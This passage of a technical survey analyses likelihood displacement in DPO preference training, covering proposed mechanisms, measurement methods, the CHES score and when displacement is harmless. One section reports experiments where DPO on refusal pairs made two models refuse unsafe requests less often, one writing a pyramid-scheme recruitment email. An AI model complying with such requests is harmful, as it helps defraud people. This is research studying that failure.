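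When the push is small, an answer other than the dispreferred one gains probability only if its own probability exceeds the sum of all the squared probabilities minus $p^-$. In the table this threshold is 0.43, and only the most probable answer is above it. If the dispreferred answer had started at 0.21 and the most probable answer at 0.40, the threshold would have been 0.08 and all three other answers would have gained. Squeezing is therefore worst when the model already gives the dispreferred answer a low probability and one other answer a high probability.

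The effect can occur without a neural network. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces it in multiclass logistic regression, a simple statistical model that ends in a softmax. *SPS* (2026) describes the same mechanism in reinforcement learning, where updates that push down rare tokens raise the softmax denominator and concentrate the output further on the most common tokens.

DPO always applies the two pushes together, however, and the preferred answer's probability then rises to 0.477 (last column of the table). The upward push cancels every score change except those of the pair itself, which brings back the separate-score result. Razin and colleagues object to squeezing as an explanation of displacement because the preferred answer's probability never falls in the setting that Ren and Sutherland analysed, which has a fixed hidden state and one-token answers. The regression test simulated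 only the updates for dispreferred responses, so it can't be used to answer this objection.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, accepts that the pushes cancel when they act on the same context, but notes that this holds only until the responses diverge. If one response begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", the pushes act on the same context at the word after "I", but not at later words. The cancellation then weakens, and the squeezing can build up over the rest of the sequence.

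To test this, Ren trained a tiny model that predicts each token from the one before it, with 16 tokens, random fixed hidden states and random training sequences. Upward pushes alone made its predictions flatter, while upward and downward pushes of equal strength made them more peaked. The result confirms that squeezing can still occur in paired training, but it concerns the shape of the predictions, not the likelihood of a preferred response.

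Ren trained language models with ten passes of SFT, then with DPO at the same learning rate. Most of the responses he tracked lost likelihood much faster during DPO than during SFT. These included strings of random words, which resemble neither response in any preference pair, so similarity to a dispreferred response can hardly explain their drop in likelihood.

To find where the missing probability went, Ren built a sequence from the model's top prediction at each position in the preferred response. The likelihood of this sequence rose steadily during DPO. The sequence may be ungrammatical and isn't what the model would generate on its own, so the finding shows where probability goes token by token, but not which complete answers become more likely.

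Ren attributes the long decline in the probability of preferred responses to the accumulated effect of other training pairs. In a dataset of $N$ pairs, each preferred response is pushed up by its own pair, but the downward pushes in the other $N-1$ pairs each slightly reduce its probability. The effect grows as training makes the dispreferred responses less probable. It should be weaker for on-policy pairs, because a model seldom samples answers to which it assigns very low probability. Ren's account also fits the summarization experiment by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, in which the preferred summaries fared worse when SFT came first, since SFT tends to make a model's predictions more peaked.

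The coefficient $\alpha^-$ from Theorem 3 suggests that the two sides are partly describing the same thing. If $a$ and $b$ are different, improbable tokens and the same third token is highly probable at both positions, the last term of the coefficient is large and the subtracted terms are small. With probabilities of 0.80 for the third token, 0.15 for $a$ and 0.05 for $b$ at both positions, the coefficient is about 0.47. Lowering the probability of $b$ in one context then raises that of the third token in the other and lowers that of $a$, which is squeezing carried from one context to another by the token vectors. By the same algebra, raising the probability of a preferred token elsewhere also raises that of $a$, so the result depends on which effects are stronger overall.

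### What the loss leaves open

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, look for the cause in the loss function. As the dispreferred probability approaches zero, the DPO loss approaches its minimum for any nonzero preferred probability. The loss is also much more sensitive to changes in small probabilities than to equal changes in large ones. In their example, the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.4 and the dispreferred one 0.1. Lowering the dispreferred probability by 0.09 adds 2.30 to the margin, while raising the preferred probability by 0.09 adds only 0.20. Cho and colleagues conclude that the dispreferred response dominates training.

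*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about models that fit the preference data perfectly. Multiplying such a model's probabilities for all the responses in the data by the same factor, and distributing the rest among responses outside the data in any way, does not change the loss. For example, if the model gave the two responses to a prompt probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, a model that gave them 0.06 and 0.02 and put 0.92 on nonsense would fit just as well.

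These arguments show that the loss doesn't prevent displacement, but not that training will cause it. The separate-score model has the same loss and the same imbalance, yet its preferred answer's probability always rises. The imbalance is in the loss's derivatives with respect to the probabilities, whereas training adjusts parameters. In the separate-score model, the loss is more sensitive to a small probability, but that probability also changes less when its score changes. These effects cancel, so the loss's gradients with respect to the two scores are exactly equal in size.

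The dominance argument is partly right when answers share parameters. The preferred response's probability can fall only if the dispreferred response has the larger gradient norm, and improbable answers often have large gradients. The dispreferred response can therefore dominate in a real model, but this happens because of the shared parameters, not the loss alone.

### Comparing real and implied win rates

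Kim and colleagues also derive a rule for which responses should become more or less probable. A response's true win rate is its average chance of beating its opponent across all the pairs in which it appears. Its model-implied win rate is the same average computed from the model's implicit rewards. According to their Theorem 1, a gradient step raises the response's probability if the true rate is higher than the implied one, and lowers it if the true rate is lower. The step is larger when the gap is wider.

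At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so it implies a win rate of 50% for every response. If an answer wins three of its five comparisons, its probability rises at first. But if later updates push its implied win rate to 70%, above the actual 60%, the next update lowers its probability, even though it is usually the preferred response. This fall corrects an overestimate and is not a cause for concern.

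However, this can't explain most reported displacement. Razin and colleagues note that real preference datasets commonly contain each prompt only once. In such datasets, each preferred response has won its only comparison, so its observed win rate is 100%. The model-implied rate is always lower, so the rule predicts that the preferred response's probability will rise at every step.

The rule fails because it leaves out shared parameters. Its formula makes the change in a response's probability depend on the square of that response's own gradient, and not on the gradients of other responses. It also implies that responses outside the data keep their probability, but the third answer in the separate-score model lost some because the probabilities must sum to one.

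Kim and colleagues' own experiments support this. After one gradient step on a single pair, the preferred response gained probability and the dispreferred one lost it, as predicted. A response similar in meaning to the preferred one also gained noticeably, which the rule doesn't predict. After one step on a larger set of pairs, many preferred responses lost probability. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to correlations in meaning between responses, which are another form of sharing.

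Kim and colleagues' single-pair result does not necessarily contradict the Persona experiment, in which single pairs did produce displacement. They took only one training step, and in the Persona experiment the probability of "Yes" in Llama-3-8B also rose at first.

### Where the accounts conflict

Most of these explanations are compatible. The loss does not fix the total probability of the two responses, and because they share parameters, lowering the probability of the rejected response can also lower that of the preferred one. The win-rate rule describes what would happen without that sharing. Earlier papers also attributed displacement to limited model capacity, large datasets or a preceding round of SFT. The Persona runs show that none of the three is necessary, though any of them may still make displacement worse.

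The squeezing account and Theorem 2 differ mainly in where the lost probability goes. In the squeezing account, it goes to whatever the model already favoured, whereas in Theorem 2 it goes to tokens whose vectors lie in the direction $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$, however improbable they were.

For one-token answers, the Persona runs fit Theorem 2 better than squeezing. In OLMo-1B, "No" was clearly the most likely answer before its probability collapsed, whereas squeezing should have raised that probability further. Neither the upward nor the downward push could have caused the fall if the hidden state had stayed fixed, so the hidden state must have changed.

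For longer answers, the evidence leans towards squeezing. Besides Ren's experiment, it includes a small test in which Jian and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for 11 × 12, then trained it with DPO on five correct and five incorrect answers from its own samples. They left the model's most probable answer out of the training data, but its probability still rose. The preferred answers also became more probable, so the test did not show displacement.

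Both mechanisms may well operate in the same training run. To separate them, researchers would need to record how probable each token that gains probability was beforehand, and how closely its vector matches the difference between the preferred and dispreferred vectors.

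## How displacement is measured in a generator

To measure displacement, one needs the model from before preference tuning, the model from after, and a fixed set of responses for both to score. Neither model has to write anything at this stage. One feeds each model the prompt followed by the response and adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. The basic procedure is short:

1. Save a copy of the model just before preference tuning. If training uses this model as the reference, the copy already exists.
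2. Pick two sets of preference pairs, one from the training data and one that training never uses (the held-out pairs).
3. Score every preferred and dispreferred response with both models, keeping the prompt format and the maximum length the same.
4. Subtract each response's log-probability before training from its log-probability afterwards.
5. Report the average change for preferred responses and for dispreferred responses separately, next to the change in the margin and in the loss.
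6. Report the share of preferred responses that became less likely, preferably with a plot of the individual changes.

The held-out pairs show whether the change extends beyond the training data that Definition 1 covers. Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much the change varies between runs. In one experiment by Razin and colleagues, the log-probability of the preferred responses in Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell by 48.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 22.1 over three runs.

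*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* gives an example of step 5. For one pair in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses were −46.761 and −47.410 before training with the paper's own method, and −46.728 and −47.520 afterwards. The margin grew by 0.143. The separate figures show that the preferred response gained 0.033 and the dispreferred one lost 0.110, so there was no displacement. In two repeat trials, the preferred response gained only 0.018 and 0.008. The paper presents these figures as a sanity check on single pairs, not as evidence about a whole dataset.

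### What a single number can hide

Suppose a held-out set has only four pairs, with these invented changes in log-probability:

| Tokens in preferred response | Change, preferred | Change, dispreferred | Change in margin | Change per token, preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2 | −6 | +4 | −0.20 |
| 20 | −4 | −12 | +8 | −0.20 |
| 50 | −5 | −15 | +10 | −0.10 |
| 400 | +20 | −2 | +22 | +0.05 |

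The preferred responses gained 2.25 units on average, so there is no displacement under the dataset form of Definition 1. But three of the four became less likely, and the median change is −3. The mean is positive only because of one long response, so it should be reported with the median and the share of responses that became less likely.

Dividing by length changes the result again. Averaging the responses' per-token changes gives −0.11, which looks like displacement, while averaging over all 480 tokens gives +0.02. Dividing by length can't change the sign for a single response, because its length is the same before and after training, but it reduces the weight of long responses in an average. Summed scores match Definition 1 and the DPO loss, while per-token scores are easier to compare across datasets, so a paper should state which it uses.

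*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* has the same problem with a related statistic, the log-ratio between a model and its reference on text the model has just written. The average of the summed log-ratios estimates the KL divergence, a standard measure of drift that is never negative. If each sum is first divided by the response's length, the average estimates a different quantity, which can be negative.

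Spelling variants mainly affect short answers. In the Persona runs where Llama-3-8B's probability of "Yes" collapsed, adding up the probabilities of all the spellings before comparing would have shown almost no loss of the intended answer. In long responses, probability can shift between paraphrases in the same way, which is harder to correct for because nobody can list every paraphrase.

Reward curves are another common source of confusion, because training software often plots implicit rewards instead of log-probabilities. If the reference model is also the starting model, the implicit reward of a preferred response is $\beta$ times its change in log-probability. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward of −2 means the log-probability fell by 20. But many plots show only the difference between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, or the reward accuracy, which is the share of pairs in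 which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. Neither shows whether the preferred response's log-probability rose or fell.

Such plots can miss differences in how likely the preferred responses are, as an experiment in *DPO-Shift* shows. It compared ordinary DPO with a variant that multiplies the dispreferred response's implicit reward by 0.99 inside the loss. On held-out pairs, the two models had nearly the same reward accuracy and distribution of margins, but the preferred responses were visibly more likely under the variant.

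### Held-out likelihoods after DPO

*DPO-Shift* also has one of the clearest pictures of displacement outside the training data. It plots the log-probabilities of preferred and dispreferred responses in UltraFeedback's test split, before and after a Llama 3-8B SFT model was trained with DPO for one pass through the dataset. Before DPO, most responses of both kinds were in a peak close to zero. After DPO, that peak was much shorter for both, some lower-probability regions contained more responses, and the average log-probability had fallen.

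This kind of plot has two limits. Responses near zero are often short, because each extra token can only lower the total, so a shrinking peak there could mostly reflect changes in short answers. The plot also doesn't show how each response moved during training. If half the responses gained 5 units and the other half lost 5, the distributions before and after could look identical. Plotting the change for each response avoids both problems, especially with the points coloured by length.

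The paper also reports perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. On the held-out preferred responses, it was 18.996 for the DPO model and 4.475 for the variant with its factor set to 0.95. The typical token therefore had a probability of about 5% under DPO and 22% under the variant. This large difference is between two trained models, so it doesn't measure how far either one moved from its starting point.

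One UltraFeedback pair that *DPO-Shift* quotes can serve as a control, because its preferred and dispreferred responses are both "Female." Its margin is zero under any model, so its DPO loss stays at 0.693 and it contributes no gradient. If "Female." becomes less likely during training, other examples must have caused the drop. Researchers could add more pairs like this to measure how much of a drop in likelihood comes from the rest of the dataset.

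### Finding out where the probability went

For a one-token answer, one can compare the probability of every token in the vocabulary before and after training to see which ones gained. When few tokens gain probability, a ranking of the largest gains can include tokens that lost it. In one OLMo-1B run of the Persona experiment, fewer than three tokens had gained by step 25, so the third place in the top three went to " coronal", which had lost about $10^{-15}$.

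Long answers need a different approach because each one has almost no probability to lose. The preferred response with a log-probability of −46.761 had a probability of about $5\times10^{-21}$. Even if that fell to zero, no other answer would become noticeably more likely. The fall matters only as a sign that training has changed the model, perhaps for a whole group of similar answers. It is therefore more useful to measure how much probability each kind of answer has gained or lost.

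The most direct way to measure displacement is to sample fresh responses to the same prompts from the model before and after training, then sort them into categories such as correct, wrong and unreadable. The share of samples in a category estimates the combined probability of all the answers in it, including paraphrases nobody listed. In their safety experiments, Razin and colleagues used a separate judge model to label each sampled response as a refusal or not. If the model being trained had labelled the responses, its labelling might also have changed during training, making the comparison unreliable.

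The sampling settings affect the result. Razin and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 when they measured refusals. The token scores are divided by the temperature before the softmax, so a value below 1 favours the most likely tokens. With two tokens at 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.7 changes the split to about 88% and 12%. This setting may be closer to what users see, but samples follow the probabilities in Definition 1 only at a temperature of 1 with no other restrictions on which tokens may appear. Rare answers also need many samples, about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing at least once an answer that comes up 1% of the time.

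A check that takes less compute is to score the model's most likely answer. The original and tuned models each write an answer by always choosing the most probable next token, and both answers are then scored under both models. If the original model's answer has lost probability and the tuned model's answer has gained it, comparing the two texts shows what kind of change took place. Jian and colleagues tracked the model's most likely answer this way in their 11 × 12 test. Choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't always produce the most probable complete answer. The method also shows only one answer per prompt, so it can't replace sampling.

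A fall in the preferred response's likelihood can't show harm without a check of this kind, since the displacement may be benign. In their safety experiments, Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT to refuse unsafe requests. When they used their full set of pairs, the log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 59.2 on average, and the model refused less often than before training. When they kept only the pairs whose two responses were least alike by the CHES score, the log-probability still fell by 45.7, but the model refused more often than before training.

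### The CHES score

The measurements so far require a finished training run. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which is the expression in Theorem 3 with every coefficient set to one, needs only the model from before training. With $h^+_k$ and $h^-_{k'}$ again standing for the hidden states of the preferred and dispreferred responses, it is

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+,y^-)=\Big\langle\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|}h^+_k,\;\sum_{k'=1}^{|y^-|}h^-_{k'}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|}h^+_k\Big\|^2$$

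A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's likelihood. Computing the score takes one pass of the data through the model, without training or gradients.

In an invented example with two-dimensional hidden states, the preferred response has the states (1, 0) and (1, 1), which add up to (2, 1). The dispreferred response has (1, 0), (1, 2) and (1, 0), which add up to (3, 2). The inner product of the sums is 8 and the squared length of the first sum is 5, so the CHES score is 8 − 5 = 3. If the labels were swapped, the score would be 8 − 13 = −5. Unlike an ordinary similarity score, CHES depends on which response is preferred, and two identical responses score zero rather than the maximum.

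Setting the coefficients to one is a considerable simplification. In the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked, a little over 69% of the coefficients were positive on average, so up to 31% had the opposite sign. Whether the score is still useful has to be tested experimentally.

### The percentile experiment

To test the score, Razin and colleagues used a random sample of 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and 9,691 pairs with human labels from AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset. They ranked the pairs by CHES and took five subsets of 512 pairs each: those with the lowest scores, those with the highest, and three centred on the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset and recorded the average change in the log-probability of that subset's preferred responses. Each run was a single pass of 16 steps in batches of 32, and they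 repeated it three times.

On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement in every model. Training made the preferred responses with the highest scores much less likely and those with the lowest scores more likely. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm, when IPO replaced DPO, and when the learning rate was five times as high or half as high.

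For comparison, Razin and colleagues also ranked the pairs by two other measures of similarity. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, adjusted for length. Pal's team had linked small edit distances to displacement in controlled settings. The other was the inner product of the hidden states at the end of the two responses. Neither measure predicted displacement. In almost all the subsets chosen by these measures, the preferred responses became more likely on average, and in the few where they became less likely, the drop was small.

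The failure of edit distance makes some sense, since it compares only the texts and ignores how the model represents them. The final hidden states do come from the model, but they cover only the last position, while the theorem sums contributions from all positions.

The experiment supports using CHES to rank groups of pairs. A perfect order of five groups would occur by chance 1 time in 120, and it occurred repeatedly. But an average over 512 pairs gives little evidence of how well the score predicts what happens to any single pair. The training was also short, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. The experiment measured the effect of training on each subset only on the pairs in that subset, so it doesn't show whether training on high-scoring pairs also lowers the likelihood of preferred responses elsewhere.

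### CHES and response length

Razin and colleagues noticed that in pairs with high scores the dispreferred response was often the longer one, and in pairs with low scores the preferred response was. A simplified case shows why. Suppose every hidden state were the same vector $h$. The score would then be

$$|y^+|\,\big(|y^-|-|y^+|\big)\,\|h\|^2$$

and its sign would depend only on which response was longer. Real hidden states differ, but their inner products are nearly always positive, so length has a similar pull.

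For Llama-3-8B, one of the ten highest-scoring UltraFeedback pairs answers a word problem about the price of two birdhouses. The preferred response reaches the right answer in 210 tokens, while the dispreferred one is a confused series of proportions that runs to 425 tokens. Few readers would call these answers similar. In one of the ten lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred response is a 508-token recipe for crab bisque, and the dispreferred response is 16 tokens long and contains no recipe.

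This complicates the percentile experiment, which used the score without correcting for length. Neither of the two rival measures was the difference in length, so some of the score's success may come from length alone. That wouldn't necessarily make the prediction spurious, because a longer dispreferred response has more positions at which training pushes probabilities down, and under the theory each of them can affect the preferred response. But if length explains most of the score's success, counting tokens would be a much simpler way to find the pairs that cause displacement.

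For choosing training data, Razin and colleagues use a version that corrects for length:

$$\overline{\mathrm{CHES}}_x(y^+,y^-)=\frac{1}{|y^+|\,|y^-|}\Big\langle\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|}h^+_k,\;\sum_{k'=1}^{|y^-|}h^-_{k'}\Big\rangle-\frac{1}{|y^+|^2}\Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|}h^+_k\Big\|^2$$

This amounts to replacing each sum of hidden states with their average. In the two-dimensional example, the score drops from 3 to about 0.08, and it would be zero if all the hidden states were the same, regardless of length. The corrected score still reflects similarity in content. Among the safety pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each.

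A more direct predictor is the inner product of the two responses' gradients. Under the condition Jian and colleagues give for a fall, a positive inner product is necessary but not sufficient. *DPO-Shift* computed it for the UltraFeedback test pairs, using Llama 3-8B after SFT, and found it positive in 71.4% of them. Gradients take much more computation than hidden states.

Comparing the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model takes the least compute. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* treats a pair as ambiguous if their log-probabilities differ by 3 or less. But two unrelated answers can easily have similar log-probabilities, and leaving out the ambiguous pairs did not consistently improve DPO's benchmark results. The paper suggests that CHES might separate the pairs better but does not test this.

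## When the fall is harmless and when it does damage

Training can improve a model while making the preferred responses less likely. Rafailov and colleagues saw this decline in their summarization model when they ran SFT before DPO, and they argue that it has to happen in this setup. Their argument is correct under its assumptions, but those assumptions hold less often than one might think.

### Why some fall is expected

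Take a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and any model $\pi$ that training has produced from it. Draw responses from the reference model and average the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

The KL divergence on the right is zero only if the two models assign the same probabilities, so any change in those probabilities makes the average negative. Rafailov and colleagues state the identity for single tokens, but it also holds for whole responses by the same algebra.

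In the three-answer example, where A and B lost probability to C, the average change in log-probability is 0.60 × (−0.69) + 0.30 × (−3.40) + 0.10 × 1.93, or about −1.24. C's large gain has little weight because the reference model writes C only one time in ten.

The identity also holds when training improves the model. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and training raises this to 90%. The right answer gains 0.59 in log-probability and the wrong one loses 1.61, so the average change is −0.51. No displacement has occurred, because the preferred answer became more likely. The average is negative because it covers everything the reference model might write, including the wrong answer.

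Rafailov and colleagues extend the argument to preferred responses by noting that developers often run SFT on the preferred responses alone and use the result as the reference model. If that model has learned to write exactly the kind of responses the dataset prefers, an average over its own responses is also an average over preferred ones, so preferred responses must become less likely on average.

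SFT rarely works that perfectly. Write $p^+$ for the distribution from which the preferred responses come. Their average change is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^+}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}\big(p^+\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(p^+\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

So preferred responses lose likelihood on average exactly when DPO leaves the model further from $p^+$ than SFT did. After perfect SFT the first term is zero, so any change to the model's distribution lowers the average. If SFT left a divergence of 5 and DPO reduced it to 3, the preferred responses would gain 2 units on average.

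This fits the summarization experiment. Without SFT, the dataset's summaries were not samples from the reference model, so the identity did not apply to them, and Rafailov and colleagues saw little trend in the average implicit reward. When they skipped SFT with a related method on a bin-picking task, implicit rewards rose.

On-policy pairs are a separate case, because both responses come from the reference model. The average changes of the preferred and dispreferred responses then add up to minus twice the KL divergence, which gives

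$$\text{average change, preferred}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{average gain in margin})-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

If the margin grows by 10 and the divergence is 3, preferred responses gain 2 units and dispreferred ones lose 8. If the divergence is 8, preferred responses lose 3 and dispreferred ones lose 13. Displacement in on-policy data therefore means that the model has diverged a lot relative to the margin it gained. The formula is exact only for fresh responses, because training can also make a model memorize the answers it saw.

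None of this shows that the fall is harmless, because the identity holds whether training improved the model or ruined it. It determines the sign of an average, but not where the probability goes. Rafailov and colleagues themselves warn that lowering the likelihood of all the data in favour of responses outside it could cause overfitting.

### Higher likelihood does not always mean better answers

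Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the models that kept the likelihood of preferred responses highest often did not write the best answers, which is evidence that displacement is not always harmful. They trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and on a larger private dataset. They compared six settings each of DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which stops widening the margin once it reaches a set size.

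During training, they recorded the average per-token log-probability of preferred responses in held-out data. They also had each model answer 433 varied prompts, and a reward model scored these answers and those of competitors, including GPT-3.5-Turbo. They passed the difference between the model's reward and the competitor's through $\sigma$ to get a win probability. This measures how well a model generates answers, not how well it judges them.

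Win probability was usually highest when the preferred responses were moderately likely. A single-bend curve fitted the results better than a straight line, with about 24% less error for the smaller model and 26% less for the larger. Very wide margins were also associated with worse answers, especially under DPO and IPO after 1,000 steps. Answer length does not seem to explain the pattern, because its correlation with likelihood was weak and not statistically significant in either model.

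Shi and colleagues call this likelihood over-optimization and attribute it to diversity. Models that assigned a lower likelihood to the preferred responses used more varied phrases across prompts, and early in training their win probability also rose. Later, their phrasing kept getting more varied, but their answers got worse.

They propose two signs that the fall has gone too far. One is a drop in entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability, computed over the ten most likely next tokens. An invented case with three tokens shows why the direction matters:

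| Stage | Preferred token | Second token | Third token | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| Moderate fall | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.52 |
| Severe fall | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

The preferred token loses probability at both steps. At first this evens out the distribution, so the entropy rises. Once another token becomes more likely than the preferred one, further losses make the distribution uneven again and the entropy falls. In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy and win probability often changed direction at about the same time.

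The other sign is a fall in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens. This happened in the hinge-loss runs, where entropy kept rising. A model in this state picks unlikely tokens more often, and its answers can become confused or switch language midway.

The study shows only a correlation because Shi and colleagues did not vary likelihood on its own. The settings that changed it also changed how far the model moved from its starting point, so the best results may come from the right amount of training. They came closest to a direct test by adding an SFT term to DPO at several strengths. When the term barely changed the likelihood of preferred responses, win probability also barely changed. This suggests the term works through likelihood, but raising likelihood did not reliably improve the answers.

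*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives some support to the simpler reading that too much training is the problem. It found consistent over-optimization with DPO, IPO and the hinge-type method SLiC in models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, at several levels of KL divergence.

It has also been difficult in later work to separate the effect of likelihood from the effects of other changes during training. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* reports better win rates after adjusting for answer length, but describes its likelihood measurements on single pairs only as "consistent with" less displacement. That wording is fair because the two improvements could have different causes.

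### The refusal experiment

The clearest evidence of damage comes from Razin and colleagues, who used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests. Both models refused less often after training.

Razin and colleagues chose Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, because developers often want to improve a model that is already fairly safe. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests for testing refusals. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a separate judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal always counted as better than a non-refusal. If both responses had the same label, the reward model PairRM chose the preferred one. The researchers trained each model on 85% of its pairs and kept the rest for testing.

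Because the models already refused so often, both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama-3-8B-Instruct initially wrote two short refusals that differed slightly in their first sentence and ended with the same offer of other help, but it wrote the email after DPO.

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO | Average change in log-probability, preferred |
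|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | −59.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | −48.1 |

The table shows refusal rates on the training prompts, but rates on the test prompts dropped by similar amounts. The training's only goal was refusal, so the trade-off with helpfulness that safety training often involves can't explain these results.

The pairs were on-policy, so some fall in the average likelihood of the models' original responses was unavoidable. The question is whether displacement caused the loss of refusals or only accompanied it. To find out which pairs were responsible, Razin and colleagues trained some fresh copies of the models only on pairs of two refusals, and others only on pairs of two non-refusals. In both cases the preferred responses became less likely, and the refusal rate dropped about as much as with the full data.

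The runs with two refusals are the stronger evidence, because their data contain no compliant answer that the model could have copied. When both responses are non-refusals, the training favours one compliant answer over another, so it's less surprising that the model becomes more compliant. PairRM's choices don't seem to matter much, since breaking ties at random led to similar results.

These runs are strong evidence that training on similar pairs caused the harm. Whether displacement itself caused it depends partly on how we describe what happened. When both responses in a pair are refusals, DPO lowers the likelihood of the dispreferred one, and if the model treats refusals alike, this lowers the likelihood of all of them. The same effect then makes the preferred refusal less likely and the model refuse less often.

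The size of the fall is also a poor guide to the harm. The log-probability of a particular refusal is the log-probability that the model refuses at all plus the log-probability that it uses those exact words if it does. Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. If refusals became rarer by the same factor on every prompt, that drop accounts for only about 0.8 units of the 48.1-unit fall, and the other 47 reflect changes in wording.

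The first part would be larger if refusals had almost vanished on some prompts. But a change of wording can clearly produce a fall this large. It must have done so when Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT on only the least similar pairs, because the model then refused more often.

### Factual questions and mathematics

Results on factual questions differed from those on open-ended writing. Shi and colleagues tested their models on general-knowledge questions, 3,610 from NaturalQuestionsOpen and 7,993 from TriviaQA. Models that gave the preferred UltraFeedback responses a higher likelihood scored better on both sets. The score measured how many words an answer shared with the reference answer, so a correct answer in different words could lose points. Shi and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o judge the answers. These scores were higher, but the trend was the same.

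More varied output could help with open-ended prompts and harm factual recall, where few answers are right. But the evidence is again a correlation. Shi and colleagues measured the likelihood of UltraFeedback responses, not of the right answers to the factual questions. A low likelihood may just be a sign that a model has moved far from its starting point and forgotten some facts.

In mathematics, the two solutions in a pair can easily be similar, because a wrong solution may match a right one until a single mistake. The identical opening lines do no harm by themselves, since their log-probabilities cancel in the margin. But after the mistake, the two solutions often continue with much the same words in slightly different contexts. Lowering the probability of those words in the wrong solution can also lower it in the right one, through the mechanisms described earlier.

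Two of the early studies reported better results when they countered the fall in the preferred response's likelihood. Pang's team added an SFT term to DPO for reasoning problems and found it crucial to their gains. Pal's team found that their modified loss, which penalizes the fall, beat DPO on a wide range of tasks.

These comparisons show that DPO could be improved, but they don't isolate the effect of displacement. An SFT term prevents the fall, but it also trains the model directly on correct solutions, which could raise accuracy by itself. Pal's team also saw gains on datasets whose paired answers differed widely in wording. They say displacement should be weaker on such datasets, so some of the gain may have had another source.

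The popularity of the SFT term doesn't settle whether the fall does damage either. Shi and colleagues list Llama 3.1 and Nemotron among the models trained with one, and they say it is meant to preserve the desired format as well as prevent the fall.

A better test would use the same correct solutions in every run, but pair them with incorrect near-copies in one run and unrelated wrong attempts in another. Researchers could then measure the likelihood of the correct solutions and how often the model's new solutions reach the right answer. If likelihood fell by 40 units and accuracy stayed the same, the model would mostly have changed its wording. If accuracy fell only in the run with near-copies, displacement would be a much more plausible cause, although near-copies might also be harder to learn from for other reasons.

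### What separates harmless from harmful cases

The three-answer example can represent all of these outcomes. The probabilities below are the same in each case, and only the judgment of which answers are acceptable changes.

| Acceptable answers | Chance of an acceptable answer before | Chance after | Comparable situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.70 | 0.99 | The model rephrases a correct answer |
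| A only | 0.60 | 0.30 | A wrong answer replaces the only right one |
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.31 | Both responses are refusals and C complies |
| C only | 0.10 | 0.69 | Both responses in the pair are poor |

Displacement is more likely to be harmless when a prompt has many acceptable answers, because the lost probability has a fair chance of moving to one of them. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following and benchmark results, and they infer that displacement may often be benign in those settings. Having many acceptable answers doesn't guarantee a good outcome, however. The models in their experiment moved towards compliance even though a refusal can be worded in countless ways.

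Similarity between the two responses in a pair also matters, although the evidence seems to conflict. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) trained three small chat models with DPO on different sets of pairs for the same UltraFeedback prompts. Pairs with closer wording were associated with larger gains on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4; the correlation between edit distance and improvement was −0.51. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the win rate rose from 12.6% to 22.4% with pairs of its own responses, but only to 14.1% with pairs from two other models.

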